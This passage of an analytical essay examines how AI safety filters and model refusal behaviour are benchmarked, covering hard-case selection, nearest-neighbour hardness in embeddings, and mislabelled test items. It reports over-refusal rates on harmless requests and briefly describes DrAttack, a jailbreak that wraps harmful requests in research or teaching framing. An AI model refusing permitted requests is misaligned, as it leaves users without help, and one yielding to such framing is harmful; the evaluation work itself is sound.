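| Fable 5.1 | 99.90 | 84 | 99.98 | 100 |
| Opus 5 | 100 | 86 | 100 | 99 |
| Sonnet 5 | 99.95 | 88 | 99.89 | 96 |
| Fable 5 | 100 | 88 | 100 | 98 |
| Mythos 5 | 100 | 89 | not offered | not offered |

Developers access the model through the API, which was tested here without standing instructions. On Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, the model has standing instructions for handling risky subjects.

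On the API, every model did much worse in the conversations, which were supposed to be harder. On Claude.ai, the gap was small, and Fable 5.1 made no errors in the conversations. Whether a case written to be difficult produces errors depends on the system under test, including its instructions.

Part of the gap on the API arises because Anthropic passes a conversation only if the model behaves appropriately throughout. If each of a conversation's ten replies had an independent 98.3% chance of being acceptable, about 84% of such conversations would pass. OpenAI avoids this problem in its simulated conversations about mental health by reporting the share of individual replies that comply with its policy.

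The conversation scores also have wide margins of error, between 3 and 6 percentage points on the API, so they don't reliably rank the five models. Hard sets are often small because good cases take a lot of work to write. For a new test on influence operations, such as networks of fake accounts, Anthropic used 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. If those 160 conversations were independent, a pass rate of 84% would have a 95% margin of error of about 6 points. But conversations from the same scenario resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

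The results for single requests are less clear-cut than the division into clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests suggests. Across 16 policy areas and seven languages, Fable 5.1 on the API responded acceptably to 94.67% of the harmful requests, almost two percentage points below Opus 5. Most of that difference came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case, the model refused to name a dose for injection but then described in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic grades this test conservatively, and many of the replies it counted as failures discouraged drug use.

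Such a reply is a borderline case of harm, even though the request came from the set of clearly harmful ones. Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests on the API, although Anthropic had picked them for their sensitive subjects. The errors near the border therefore came from the standard set, which sounded easier, and a tester who had assumed it was easy would have misread them.

The instructions on Claude.ai raised the share of acceptable replies to harmful requests from 94.67% to 99.53%. They also raised the refusal rate on harmless requests from zero to 0.34%. This second increase is small, and we can see it only because Anthropic reports the two error rates separately.

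### Hard cases in filter benchmarks

XSTest also defines hard cases by design, with harmless questions about things like killing a Python process. Zaratiana and colleagues used a version in which filters judge replies. PolyGuard, a multilingual filter, had the highest average F1 of the seven filters on their prompt tests, at 89.4 out of 100, but the lowest on this version of XSTest, at 63.4. WildGuard scored 94.7 on the same set, compared with 74.3 for GLiGuard, Zaratiana and colleagues' own filter.

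XSTest covers only a narrow kind of difficulty, though. A filter could learn that words such as "kill" are often innocent and still block every question about pathogens. Anthropic's harmless requests test for needless refusals more broadly, because the company chose them by subject, in the same 16 policy areas as its harmful requests. Fable 5.1's perfect score on them suggests that such a set also needs regular replacement, at least for testing the best models.

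The training data for HaloGuard 1.0, the filter trained on matched pairs of requests, is divided into harmful items, harmless items at the boundary, and shared harmless items. A tester who divided a test set the same way could report one false positive rate for boundary items and another for the remaining harmless ones, but only one false negative rate, because all the harmful items are in one group.

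### A middle label

Alibaba's filter Qwen3Guard can label a text "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", with the last label meant for cases where the answer depends on the policy. But most test sets have only two labels, so evaluators have to count "controversial" as either "safe" or "unsafe". Zaratiana and colleagues converted such verdicts to each test set's labels before calculating F1.

The choice can make a large difference. Suppose a filter with three labels gives these invented results on 1,000 texts:

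| | Unsafe | Controversial | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 harmful texts | 170 | 20 | 10 |
| 800 harmless texts | 30 | 50 | 720 |

If "controversial" counts as harmful, the filter misses 10 harmful texts and wrongly flags 80 harmless ones. Its false negative rate is 5%, its false positive rate is 10%, and its F1 is about 0.81. If "controversial" counts as harmless, the false negative rate rises to 15%, the false positive rate drops to 3.75%, and F1 is 0.85. The filter's labels are the same in both cases, so a comparison with a two-label filter may depend as much on this conversion as on the filter's quality.

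A tester learns more by keeping the three labels separate. In the table, 70 texts are in the middle group, and an operator could send them to a person for review. The other 40 mistakes are 10 harmful texts labelled "safe" and 30 harmless ones labelled "unsafe". For these, the filter's label did not indicate that the text might be borderline.

A middle label comes close to reporting border errors separately, but the filter itself determines which texts count as borderline. Two filters will usually put different texts in the middle group, so their error rates outside that group cover different texts. A developer could also reduce the number of errors outside the group by training the filter to use the middle label more often. Hardness calculated from a reference set would not depend on the filter, so every filter could be tested on the same easy and hard texts.

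### What one added rule did to GLiGuard

The effect of ignoring such differences is visible in an experiment on GLiGuard's prompt tests. The filter has one component that decides whether a prompt is safe, another that assigns categories of harm, and a third that looks for jailbreak techniques. Zaratiana and colleagues tried out different rules for combining them. Under the harm rule, which they also tried on replies, an objection from either of the first two components makes a prompt unsafe. Under the full rule, an objection from any of the three is enough. The F1 scores were:

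| Test set | Safety component only | With harm rule | With full rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | 93.4 | 97.7 | 98.7 |
| HarmBench | 95.8 | 99.0 | 99.3 |
| WildGuardTest | 87.4 | 87.5 | 87.4 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 85.7 | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 73.0 | 69.0 | 66.9 |
| Average | 87.0 | 87.7 | 87.3 |

The harm rule raised F1 by 4.3 points on SimpleSafetyTests and by 3.2 on HarmBench, two sets with a high proportion of clearly harmful or adversarial prompts. It lowered F1 by 4.0 points on OpenAI Moderation. Average F1 changed by only 0.7 points, and the developers adopted the rule because it gave the best average.

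Both added rules can only change a verdict from safe to unsafe, so they can reduce missed harmful prompts but can also add false alarms. Almost any rule that flags more prompts will look good on a set with few harmless ones, because there is little room for false alarms. The loss appears on sets with more harmless prompts. Zaratiana and colleagues attribute the 6.1-point drop under the full rule to extra false positives on "ambiguous or borderline prompts".

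Whether the harm rule looked like an improvement depended on the choice of test sets. Without SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, the rule would lower the average across the remaining three sets from about 82.0 to 80.6. An operator whose users mostly ask innocent questions about sensitive subjects might reasonably reject the rule that the developers adopted.

The same two kinds of test set also disagree about which filters are good. These are the F1 scores of all seven filters in the comparison:

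| Filter | OpenAI Moderation | HarmBench | Average of five prompt sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| NemoGuard | 81.0 | 75.2 | 84.6 |
| ShieldGemma | 80.5 | 57.3 | 69.6 |
| PolyGuard | 74.1 | 98.7 | 89.4 |
| LlamaGuard4 | 73.5 | 97.2 | 82.5 |
| WildGuard | 72.1 | 98.9 | 88.0 |
| GLiGuard | 69.0 | 99.0 | 87.7 |
| Qwen3Guard | 68.8 | 100.0 | 88.7 |

The seven filters rank in nearly opposite order on the two sets, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Qwen3Guard is first on HarmBench and last on OpenAI Moderation. This may be because filters that flag readily do well on plainly harmful material and badly on ambiguous material, though seven filters are a small sample.

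These scores are only indirect evidence about hardness. Nobody in this comparison measured how hard the individual prompts were, and the sets also differ in topics, labelling policies and shares of harmful items. A filter could score low on OpenAI Moderation partly because it learned a different policy from the one behind the labels. Testing the explanation about borderline prompts would require sorting the prompts within each set by difficulty and counting the two kinds of error at each level.

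### Design, past failure and geometry

The methods used so far select hard cases by the author's design or by past failure. kDN would add a third basis, the geometry of the labelled data. Each supports different conclusions:

| Basis for "hard" | Examples | What errors on the hard cases can reveal | What they can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author's design | XSTest, Anthropic's simulated users | Whether a system copes with a known difficulty, such as alarming words | How it does on difficulties that the author didn't think of |
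| Past failure | OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, ExpGuard's hard items | Whether a new system has fixed or inherited old mistakes | Why the cases are hard, or how a new system compares fairly with the ones that selected them |
| Geometry | kDN | Whether errors cluster where harmful and harmless texts lie close together | Whether texts that lie close together are similar in the way that matters to the policy |

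Errors are easiest to explain on test cases that were deliberately designed. If a filter blocks the question about killing a Python process but passes a plainer one about stopping a program, the word "kill" very likely caused the error. A high kDN doesn't identify the cause, so somebody would still have to read the neighbouring texts to find it.

Choosing hard cases by past failure ensures that they have caused trouble for a real system. It requires no theory of what makes a text difficult, and it will pick up strange cases that selection by experts or embeddings would miss. But it mixes borderline cases with plain ones that a model happened to get wrong. If a filter wrongly blocked bread recipes, for example, those recipes would enter the hard set, and the next filter's errors on that set would be a poor guide to its behaviour near the policy's border. ExpGuard reduces this problem by using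 several filters, so that a mistake peculiar to one of them is not enough to classify an item as hard.

A tester could compute kDN, a geometric measure of hardness, for every prompt in an existing test set such as OpenAI Moderation or HarmBench, without writing new cases or running the filter under test. Each hardness stratum could include both harmful and harmless items. Neither XSTest nor the Production Benchmarks provides such a difficulty value for each item.

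The three methods can disagree about the request for an injection dose. Grouping requests by design places it among the clearly harmful ones, while grouping them by past failure now makes it a hard case, at least for Fable 5.1. Its kDN would be high if the reference set included many similar questions from nurses and drug counsellors, labelled harmless. If the set included only requests from people looking for drugs, its kDN would be close to zero, and a report by hardness would list the failure among the errors on easy cases.

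## Does nearest-neighbour hardness still work when the items are texts?

The kDN of the question about an injection dose depends on the embedding as well as on the reference set. In tables, kDN similarly depends on which columns are used. Cao, Bernard and colleagues (2020), in *A Novel Random Forest Dissimilarity Measure for Multi-View Learning*, plotted a well-known iris dataset twice, using a different pair of measurements each time, and marked the same flower in both plots. The flower lies among another species in one plot, where its kDN is likely to be 1, and in the middle of its own species in the other, where its kDN is likely to be 0.

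With tabular data, a tester can at least name the columns and argue about which ones to include. But the coordinates of an embedding usually have no individual meaning, so the tester has to accept or reject the embedding as a whole.

### The same text under fourteen representations

The fake news study *DRES* measured how much the choice of text representation matters. It covers political statements (the Liar collection), tweets about COVID, and news articles. The study turned each text into numbers in 14 ways, from Word2Vec, which gives every word a fixed list of numbers, to large language models such as Mistral. For each representation, it computed a text's hardness from its five nearest neighbours.

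More than half of the news articles had a gap above 0.5 between their highest and lowest hardness, and a quarter had a gap above 0.7. With five neighbours, kDN moves in steps of 0.2, so a gap above 0.5 means that the number of neighbours with a different label from the article changed by at least three. Such an article could be an easy case under one representation and a hard case under another. Gaps above 0.4 were also common in the other two collections.

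These figures probably overstate the disagreement. A single unusual value among the 14 can make the gap between the highest and lowest large, and each value is based on only five neighbours. If each neighbour of an article had a 20% chance of carrying the other label, independently in all 14 representations, the article would be equally hard in all of them. Yet about 56% of such articles would have a gap above 0.5 by chance, and about 9% would have a gap above 0.7. Real neighbour lists overlap between representations, so chance gaps should be less common than this, but they must account for some of the measured disagreement.

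Some of the 14 representations were also poor choices for the task. On the news articles, a group of classifiers using only BERT's representation had an F1 of 0.82, while the same kinds of classifier using Mistral's had 0.95. None of the 14 came from an embedding model built for comparing whole sentences. A tester who used good sentence embeddings and more neighbours might well find smaller gaps.

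*DRES* makes use of the disagreement to classify new articles. Because these have no labels yet, the system averages the kDN values of the nearest training articles:

estimated hardness = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_k) ÷ k

If the five neighbours have kDN values of 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the estimate is their mean, 0.28. The system repeats this for every representation and picks the one with the lowest estimate. It then selects the classifiers that did best on nearby articles and combines their votes.

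Compared with combining all 140 available classifiers, choosing the representation in this way raised F1 from 0.243 to 0.345 on Liar, from 0.941 to 0.955 on the tweets, and from 0.950 to 0.971 on the news articles. Scores on Liar are low because it has six grades of truthfulness. The labels of neighbouring texts therefore carry information about errors, at least for classifiers that work from the same embeddings.

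A safety filter usually has its own internal representation, so this is only weak evidence that kDN would predict its errors. Fine-tuned language models, the closest thing in the study to such a filter, had mixed results. Llama 3 reached 0.995 on the news articles, above the system's best score of 0.986, but did worse than the system on the tweets and Liar.

The study also estimates that a perfect choice of representation would bring F1 on Liar to 0.832, and takes this as a reason to look for better estimates of hardness. That number shouldn't be given much weight, because with six labels, at least one of 14 independent random guesses would be right about 92% of the time.

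The gains also don't show which hardness value a tester should report. The system benefits when representations disagree, because it can pick the easiest one for each article. A tester needs one value per item, and reporting the lowest of the 14 values would make almost every item look easy. In the example with the 20% chance, over 99% of articles would have a kDN of 0 in at least one representation.

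### Topic, wording and intent

Embedding models learn which texts to place close together from training examples that often favour texts on the same topic. *StaRSE* (2026), a Russian sentence encoder, was trained on pairs of adjacent sentences, which usually share a topic but needn't mean the same thing. Its developers also dropped pairs with too few words in common. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) criticises the scale researchers commonly use to rate similarity of meaning for relying mainly on topic and leaving out negation.

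Small changes in wording often determine whether a text violates a safety policy. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with two long sentences about research grants that differ by two words. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, was 0.96. Negating one of the sentences raised it to 0.98. This is a single example, but *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) found more generally that, among pairs of sentences differing in only one phrase, pairs that shared more words had more similar embeddings. The embedding of a long harmless prompt could therefore be very close to that of a version with one harmful clause.

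Tone can also affect the distance between embeddings. *Finding Common Ground* (2026), a study of social media users, argues that two people who write about unrelated topics in a similar academic tone will have closer embeddings than two who write about the same niche subject in different tones.

To see what this does to kDN, take the harmless question "How do I open my locked car without a key?" and a harmful counterpart, "How do I open a stranger's locked car without a key?" The table gives invented distances from the harmless question in two embeddings, one that mostly reflects topic and wording and one that mostly reflects intent:

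| Text in the reference set | Label | Distance by topic | Distance by intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I open a stranger's locked car without a key? | harmful | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| How can I get into somebody else's car without the key? | harmful | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| How do I start a stolen car without a key? | harmful | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| I locked my keys in my car. What now? | harmless | 0.40 | 0.20 |
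| How do I open my front door without a key? | harmless | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Can my car dealer make me a spare key? | harmless | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| How much does a locksmith charge? | harmless | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| What should I do if my suitcase lock jams? | harmless | 0.75 | 0.45 |

When distance is measured by topic, the question's five nearest texts are the three harmful texts and two harmless ones, so its kDN is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. When distance is measured by intent, all five nearest texts are harmless, so its kDN is 0. The harmful counterpart would probably also have a kDN of 0.6 by topic, because its five nearest texts would include the original question and two other harmless texts.

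The value of 0.6 isn't unreasonable for this pair, since the two questions differ very little and a weak filter could confuse them. The measure is more misleading for blunt requests. "How do I steal a car?" shares a topic with many harmless questions about cars, so its kDN by topic might be 0.8, although nobody would call it borderline. With this kind of embedding, kDN mainly measures how mixed the labels are within a topic. If a filter let the request through, a report that separates errors by hardness would count this glaring error as an understandable one.

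Something similar could happen with a real test set. For *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) asked native speakers in seven Southeast Asian countries to write safe and unsafe prompts about the same local topics, 1,338 in all. An embedding that groups prompts by topic would place many safe and unsafe prompts side by side, so those prompts would have a high kDN. But filters easily separated the safe prompts from the unsafe ones. LlamaGuard-3 8B, a filter from Meta, had an area under the precision-recall curve of 97.3 out of 100 on the English versions.

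The same filter scored only 56.7 on English prompts that ask for content about local taboos. These prompts formed fairly distinct clusters by country when mapped with a multilingual embedding model. Part of the difference in scores must come from the labels, because this second set has more ambiguous prompts and a different share of harmful ones. Nobody computed kDN for either set, but a tester who did so with a topic-based embedding could easily find higher values for the prompts that filters handle well.

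### Evidence that embeddings reflect harm

Embeddings carry some information about intent. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a prompt filter built directly on BGE, a general embedding model. Harmful and harmless prompts were far enough apart for the filter to work, and the paper attributes this to the embeddings capturing the main intent of a prompt.

The filter did badly on DrAttack, a type of jailbreak that hides a harmful request inside something like a research or teaching scenario. It gave these prompts an average probability of 0.05 of being harmful. According to the paper, the harmless framing moves a prompt towards the region between the two groups. A DrAttack prompt would probably have many harmless neighbours and so a high kDN, which would be a useful warning in this case.

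Embeddings may also help predict which whole classes are hard. *GeoHard* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) studied eight collections of texts with three labels each, such as positive, neutral and negative. The neutral class had the lowest F1 in every collection for all three fine-tuned models. The paper's measure rates a class as harder if its texts are more spread out and if its centre is closer to the centres of the other classes. The measure's correlation with model performance on each class averaged 0.89.

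Cai and colleagues also took three measures that start from single items and combined the items' values into one value per class. These measures did much worse, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.29. One of them uses the similarity between an item and its eight closest training texts, but ignores the labels of those texts. Cai and colleagues didn't test kDN. With only three classes per collection, a single correlation can also be very high or very low by chance.

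The result is hard to apply to a filter with two labels. The distance between the two centres is the same for both classes, so only their spread can make one score as harder than the other. In a broad test set, the more spread-out class would usually be the harmless one, since it can include anything from bread recipes to questions about poisons. A tester would learn very little from this about which errors to expect.

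### Crowded neighbourhoods in many dimensions

Even a good embedding has hundreds of dimensions, and distances behave oddly in so many dimensions. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) is the main source on one consequence. It starts from a known effect, the concentration of distances. If the points' coordinates are independent random numbers, the average distance grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, while the spread of the distances stays about the same.

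If coordinates are drawn from a standard normal distribution, the distance between two points in three dimensions averages about 2.3, with a standard deviation of 0.95. In 768 dimensions, a common size for embeddings, the average is about 39 and the standard deviation about 1. If text embeddings were distributed this way, most texts would be almost equally far from any given text, and a slight change could give it different nearest neighbours. The effect is weaker in real embeddings because their coordinates are related, which reduces the effective number of dimensions.

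Radovanović and colleagues examined which points become other points' nearest neighbours. If every point has a list of its k nearest neighbours, a point appears in k lists on average. In three dimensions, most points appear in roughly k lists. In a simulation with 10,000 points, 100 dimensions and k = 5, a few points, which they call hubs, appeared in hundreds of lists. Since the average stays at k, many other points must appear in very few lists or none.

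Hubs arise because some points lie nearer the centre of the data, which makes them closer than average to all the other points. This effect grows with the number of dimensions. Real data usually forms clusters, and hubs tend to lie near the centre of a cluster.

The paper also counts how often each point appears in the neighbour list of an item with a different label. The sum of these counts, divided by the total number of places in the lists, is the data set's average kDN. Across 50 data sets, this average had almost no correlation with hub strength (−0.08), so hubs don't make a data set look harder overall. The average depended much more on whether the natural clusters in the data had mixed labels. For 2,000 film reviews represented by their word counts, it was 0.398, compared with the roughly 0.5 expected if two equally common labels were mixed at random.

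A few texts can heavily skew a report by hardness. Suppose a hub with the wrong label is among the five nearest neighbours of 200 test items. Correcting that label would change the kDN of each of the 200 items by 0.2, which could move many of them into another stratum.

Hubs also occur in modern text embeddings. Nielsen and Hansen (2023), in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, found strong hubs in four widely used models' embeddings of 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts. To reduce the hubs, they first reshaped each coordinate to follow a normal distribution and scaled all embeddings to the same length, then replaced each distance with an estimate of the probability that the two texts are each other's nearest neighbours. The error rate of a vote among neighbours fell by 7% to 9%, for example from 0.295 to 0.272.

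On AG News, a collection of news texts where hubs were weak, the same treatment made almost no difference to these models. Nielsen and Hansen suspect that it can do more harm than good when there are few hubs to remove, so a tester should count hubs before correcting for them. This check is still necessary with newer models. According to *GICDM* (2026), a study of image embeddings, 10% of the images never appeared in any list of five neighbours even in the least affected case.

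Simply deleting the hubs would be a mistake, because some of them evidently hold information about the border that a tester wants to find. Radovanović and colleagues removed training points from several data sets, starting with those that most often appeared as neighbours of items with another label. This reduced the accuracy of support vector machines, which are classifiers that model the border explicitly, more than removing points at random did.

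### Copies, templates and translations

Exact copies produce extreme hubs. The 20 Newsgroups data contained 268 blank posts. Nielsen and Hansen found that ten of them each appeared in the neighbour lists of more than 100 other posts, while 252 appeared in none. Each list held ten neighbours, and the blank posts presumably all had the same embedding, so the search probably returned the same ten blank posts every time.

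Safety benchmarks rarely consist of blank texts, but their authors often fill in templates or rephrase the same request several times. If m of an item's k neighbours are paraphrases with the same label, and a share q of the remaining neighbours disagree, then:

kDN = (1 − m ÷ k) × q

A harmful prompt in a mixed area, where 60% of the unrelated texts are harmless, would have a kDN of about 0.6 without paraphrases. With four paraphrases among its five neighbours, its kDN would be about 0.12 on average, and with five it would be exactly 0. The prompt would be no easier for a filter to classify. A benchmark author can thus make a hard case look easy by adding paraphrases of it.

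Tasawong and colleagues used three templates for their prompts about taboos, which ask for content that encourages the forbidden act, instructions for it, or misleading content that presents it as something people should do. A prompt can therefore have two similar prompts about the same taboo, which often share its label. Translations could have an even larger effect, because the general part of the benchmark contains each prompt in eight languages. If a multilingual embedding model matched translations perfectly, all eight versions of a prompt would have the same embedding. With k = 5, each prompt's nearest neighbours would then all be its own translations, with the same label, and every kDN would be 0.

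Matched pairs, like those in XSTest, have the opposite effect. If every prompt has a near-identical counterpart with the other label, every prompt's kDN will be at least 0.2 with five neighbours. The same prompt could get different values in two benchmarks just because the other prompts were written differently.

A tester can prevent most of this by ignoring an item's neighbours if they come from the same template or are paraphrases or translations of the same text. Benchmark developers would have to publish which items are related, because finding paraphrases automatically requires another similarity measure, with the same weaknesses.

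### When the harm depends on the prompt

When a filter checks responses, nearest-neighbour hardness can also mislead if the tester embeds only the reply. The reply "Yes, two spoonfuls should be enough" is harmless after a question about baking powder and harmful after a question about secretly sedating somebody. Without the question, both copies have the same position and the same neighbours, so they may look like border cases even though each is clear in context.

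Filters use this context, sometimes too much. Tasawong and colleagues sorted pairs of prompts and responses into four groups and checked whether LlamaGuard-3 8B labelled both parts correctly. It did so for 87% of pairs in which both parts were safe, but for only about 55% of pairs in which both were harmful. It called both parts safe in a quarter of those harmful pairs. When a harmful response followed a safe prompt, it mislabelled at least one part in over 99% of pairs, often by calling both safe.

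That last figure may partly reflect how the researchers handled ambiguous texts. They counted "sensitive" prompts as safe and "sensitive" responses as harmful. An ambiguous response to an ambiguous prompt would therefore count as a harmful response to a safe prompt, even though the two may be equally objectionable.

The researchers also hid the prompt while the filter judged the response. Among pairs with a harmful prompt and a harmful response, the share in which the filter labelled the prompt harmful but the response safe rose from 16% to 26%. Among pairs with a harmful prompt and a safe response, the share in which it labelled both harmful fell from 4% to 1%. Seeing the prompt had therefore helped the filter catch harmful responses, but had also led it to mislabel a few safe ones. Tasawong and colleagues think the filter was partly judging responses by their prompts.

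Embedding the whole exchange seems better than embedding the response alone, since it at least separates the two answers about spoonfuls. But in a long exchange, the embedding mostly reflects the rest of the conversation. A harmful response to a harmless prompt would then lie among harmless exchanges and have a kDN near 1, the same value as a mislabelled item. A conversation that slowly turns harmful might have no useful neighbours unless the reference set includes others that develop the same way.

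### When the embedding model changes

Developers regularly replace their models, and a new model produces different embeddings for the same text. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, tested how such changes could affect a toxicity detector. They took 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, and trained a simple classifier on embeddings from a language model. They then altered the embeddings of the test comments without retraining the classifier.

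They measured how well the classifier ranked toxic comments above harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score fell from between 0.85 and 0.90 to about 0.50 after they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.028 to each coordinate. The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so an operator watching its confidence might not have noticed the failure.

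Sahoo and colleagues describe the critical amount of noise, 0.02, as a shift of about one degree. However, the noise affects each of 896 coordinates, so by their own formula its total length is about 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6. The embedding has a length of 1, so noise of this size turns it by about 31 degrees. The noise was also artificial, and they acknowledge that real updates may behave differently. The experiment shows that a classifier can fail badly when its embeddings change after training, but not that an ordinary update would cause this.

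They also compared a base model with an instruction-tuned one, which had further training to follow instructions. Toxic and harmless comments were less clearly separated in the instruction-tuned model, where 18.7% of comments lay closer to the centre of the wrong class, against 12.3% in the base model. The instruction-tuned model was also larger, with 4 billion parameters against 0.6 billion, so the difference may not come from the tuning. Whatever the cause, the same comments would probably also have different kDN values in the two models.

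kDN is less fragile than a frozen classifier in one respect. If an update merely rotated all the embeddings, the classifier could fail completely while every distance, and so every kDN, stayed the same. This only holds if the tester embeds the reference set and the test items again with the new model. Distances between old and new embeddings would be meaningless.

Real updates will usually change some neighbourhoods, so the tester has to recompute the strata as well. Otherwise, a change in the embedding could look like a change in the filter. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 60 of 800 harmless texts, and a tester sorts the same verdicts with two versions of an embedding model (the numbers are invented):

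| Harmless texts | Wrongly flagged, old embedding | Wrongly flagged, new embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 of 600 (3.3%) | 30 of 600 (5.0%) |
| Hard | 40 of 200 (20.0%) | 30 of 200 (15.0%) |

If the tester sorts the verdicts into hard and easy cases with a different embedding, the filter can seem to have improved on hard cases and got worse on easy ones, even though no verdict has changed. To compare this year's filter with last year's, the tester would have to sort both sets of verdicts by the same embedding.

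### Fixing one embedding or averaging several

A defender of the method could reply that standardisation would solve these problems. Testers could agree on one openly available embedding model, keep a copy of that version, and publish it with the reference set, the distance measure and the value of k. Anyone could then reproduce the strata exactly. Alternatively, testers could average kDN over several embeddings so that the result doesn't depend on a single model.

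A fixed embedding would stop a developer from trying several models and reporting the one that makes its filter's errors look borderline. Averaging across embeddings would reduce noise. If each of five neighbours has a 20% chance of disagreeing, a single kDN has a standard deviation of about 0.18. Averaging over 14 independent embeddings would lower this to about 0.05, but real embeddings are not independent, so the improvement would be smaller.

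Averaging kDN across embeddings can make a text look like a border case even though no embedding places it near a border. For example, a text with a kDN of 0 in half of the embeddings and 1 in the other half would have an average of 0.5. Publishing the spread along with the average would at least reveal such texts.

Neither solution ensures that texts close together in the embedding are also close under the policy. If all the embeddings give too much weight to topic, their average will too, and the request to steal a car will consistently be placed in the hard stratum. A fixed model will become outdated as people adopt new slang and kinds of jailbreak that it represents poorly. Before relying on the strata, a tester would need to read a sample from each and check whether the policy is harder to apply to the texts with a high kDN.

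## If people disagree about the label, is a mistake near the border a mistake?

A tester who reads a sample from the hard stratum will probably find some mislabelled items, whose recorded label is plainly wrong under the policy. The sample will also contain contested items, on which careful people disagree because the policy is unclear or their values differ. Both kinds are concentrated in the hard stratum, so its error rate partly reflects problems with the test set's labels rather than the filter's performance.

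Suppose that 900 of 1,000 texts are clear cases and 100 are near the border, and that annotators mislabelled 4% of the clear cases and 20% of the border cases. The 36 mislabelled clear cases have a high kDN because their correctly labelled neighbours have a different label, so they join the 100 border cases in the hard stratum. That stratum then has 136 texts, of which 56 are mislabelled. A filter that applied the policy perfectly would have a measured error rate of 41% on hard texts and 0% on easy ones, and a reader would wrongly conclude that it performs poorly near the border. Moving texts with a kDN near 1 to a separate stratum would remove most of the 36 mislabelled clear cases from the hard stratum, but not the 20 mislabelled border cases.

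Real data can be even worse, at least for images. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. People have since relabelled these images, and according to the new labels, 11.1% of the originals were wrong. Of the images that all 66 classifiers in the main analysis got wrong, 61% were mislabelled. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no classifier recognised, which is what a hard test set is supposed to contain.

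Guo also ranked the images by the average probability that the 66 classifiers gave to the recorded label. Instance hardness, as Smith and colleagues defined it, is one minus this average. Among the hardest 4% or so of images, 58% had a wrong label. A milder cut-off, failure by a single classifier, included about a quarter of the images, and 28% of those were mislabelled.

But a hard set doesn't have to be full of wrong labels. To make ImageNet-A, people took photographs that one type of classifier got wrong and picked out clear pictures of single objects. An annotator who labelled a sample without seeing the original labels found that 10% of the original labels were wrong, about the same as in ImageNet as a whole.

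### HaloGuard's review of its own failures

*HaloGuard 1.0* checks public safety benchmarks for wrong labels. It compares 1,420 of its filter's failures, from two rounds of testing in English, with the filter's "constitution", the written policy used to generate its training data. It attributes 731 failures (51.5%) to wrong benchmark labels and 648 (45.6%) to errors by the filter, and leaves 41 (2.9%) unresolved as controversial.

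According to the developers, 77% of the harmful prompts that the filter had apparently missed were harmless prompts with the wrong label, while only 3% of the prompts it had apparently flagged by mistake were actually harmful. Correcting the labels reduced the smaller version's false negative rate from 9.5% to 3.1% and its false positive rate from 4.3% to 3.2%.

The developers had an obvious interest in this result, which they use to argue that most of the filter's apparent misses are not real ones. They also judged the benchmarks by their own policy, the same one the filter learned from. The benchmarks' annotators had applied other policies, so "mislabelled" may sometimes just mean "labelled under a different policy". Few people would object to calling a request for a joke about men harmless. But the developers also cleared a Spanish prompt about how to "stalk" photos on Facebook, reasoning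 that looking at public photos is legal. Someone with a stricter harassment policy could reasonably keep the original label.

In their favour, they accepted 97% of the false positives as real errors, still counted the controversial cases as failures, and published the original scores next to the corrected ones.

A more basic problem with reviewing only failures is that it can raise the filter's score but never lower it. With two labels, if the filter disagrees with a wrong label, the filter must be right. Suppose a benchmark wrongly labels 100 harmless prompts as harmful, and a filter lets 80 through and flags 20. The review will find the 80 and count them as correct, but nobody will look at the other 20, which are false alarms still counted as successes. HaloGuard's developers describe their corrected scores as conservative because they hadn't reviewed every failure. Reviewing the remaining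 failures could have raised the scores, but reviewing the successes would have lowered them.

Zaratiana and colleagues also attribute a substantial share of GLiGuard's apparent errors to ambiguous or arguably incorrect labels. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes a filter that looks up the relevant policy before judging a text. The paper gives examples of text it considers unsafe but the benchmark labelled safe, the reverse of most of HaloGuard's examples. One is a reply explaining how to treat diabetes with cinnamon and raw eggs, which the paper calls unsafe because its policy forbids presenting false information as fact. Benchmarks may well contain errors in both directions, but these reviews don't show how common each kind is across a whole test set.

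### Slips, unclear policies and different values

Whether a filter has made a mistake depends partly on why people disagree about the label. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three reasons for disagreement: slips in applying the instructions, unclear policies, and differences in values.

They looked for all three in DICES, a collection of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They used 350 of the conversations, each rated by 123 people. For each rater, they fitted a short set of rules that predicts the rater's labels from features of the conversation, such as a false claim or a change of subject. They did the same for labels from safety experts. A rule that appears only in a rater's set indicates where that person departs from the experts. They had earlier checked the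 method by telling a language model to label texts twice, first treating weapons as safe and then treating drugs as safe. The fitted rules recovered the difference.

Some raters misapplied the instructions, which asked about the chatbot's reply. They labelled a conversation unsafe when the user had said something harmful, even if the chatbot responded safely. A filter that classifies one of these safe replies as safe hasn't made a mistake, even though its output doesn't match the label. A benchmark's developers can fix such labels by clarifying the instructions, adding quality checks and having the affected items labelled again.

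Other disagreements arose when the chatbot changed the subject instead of objecting to what the user had said. The experts called this safe, while some raters thought it tacitly accepted a harmful statement. The policy had no clear rule on whether changing the subject was enough, so neither verdict is clearly a mistake until the policy's writers add one and have these items relabelled.

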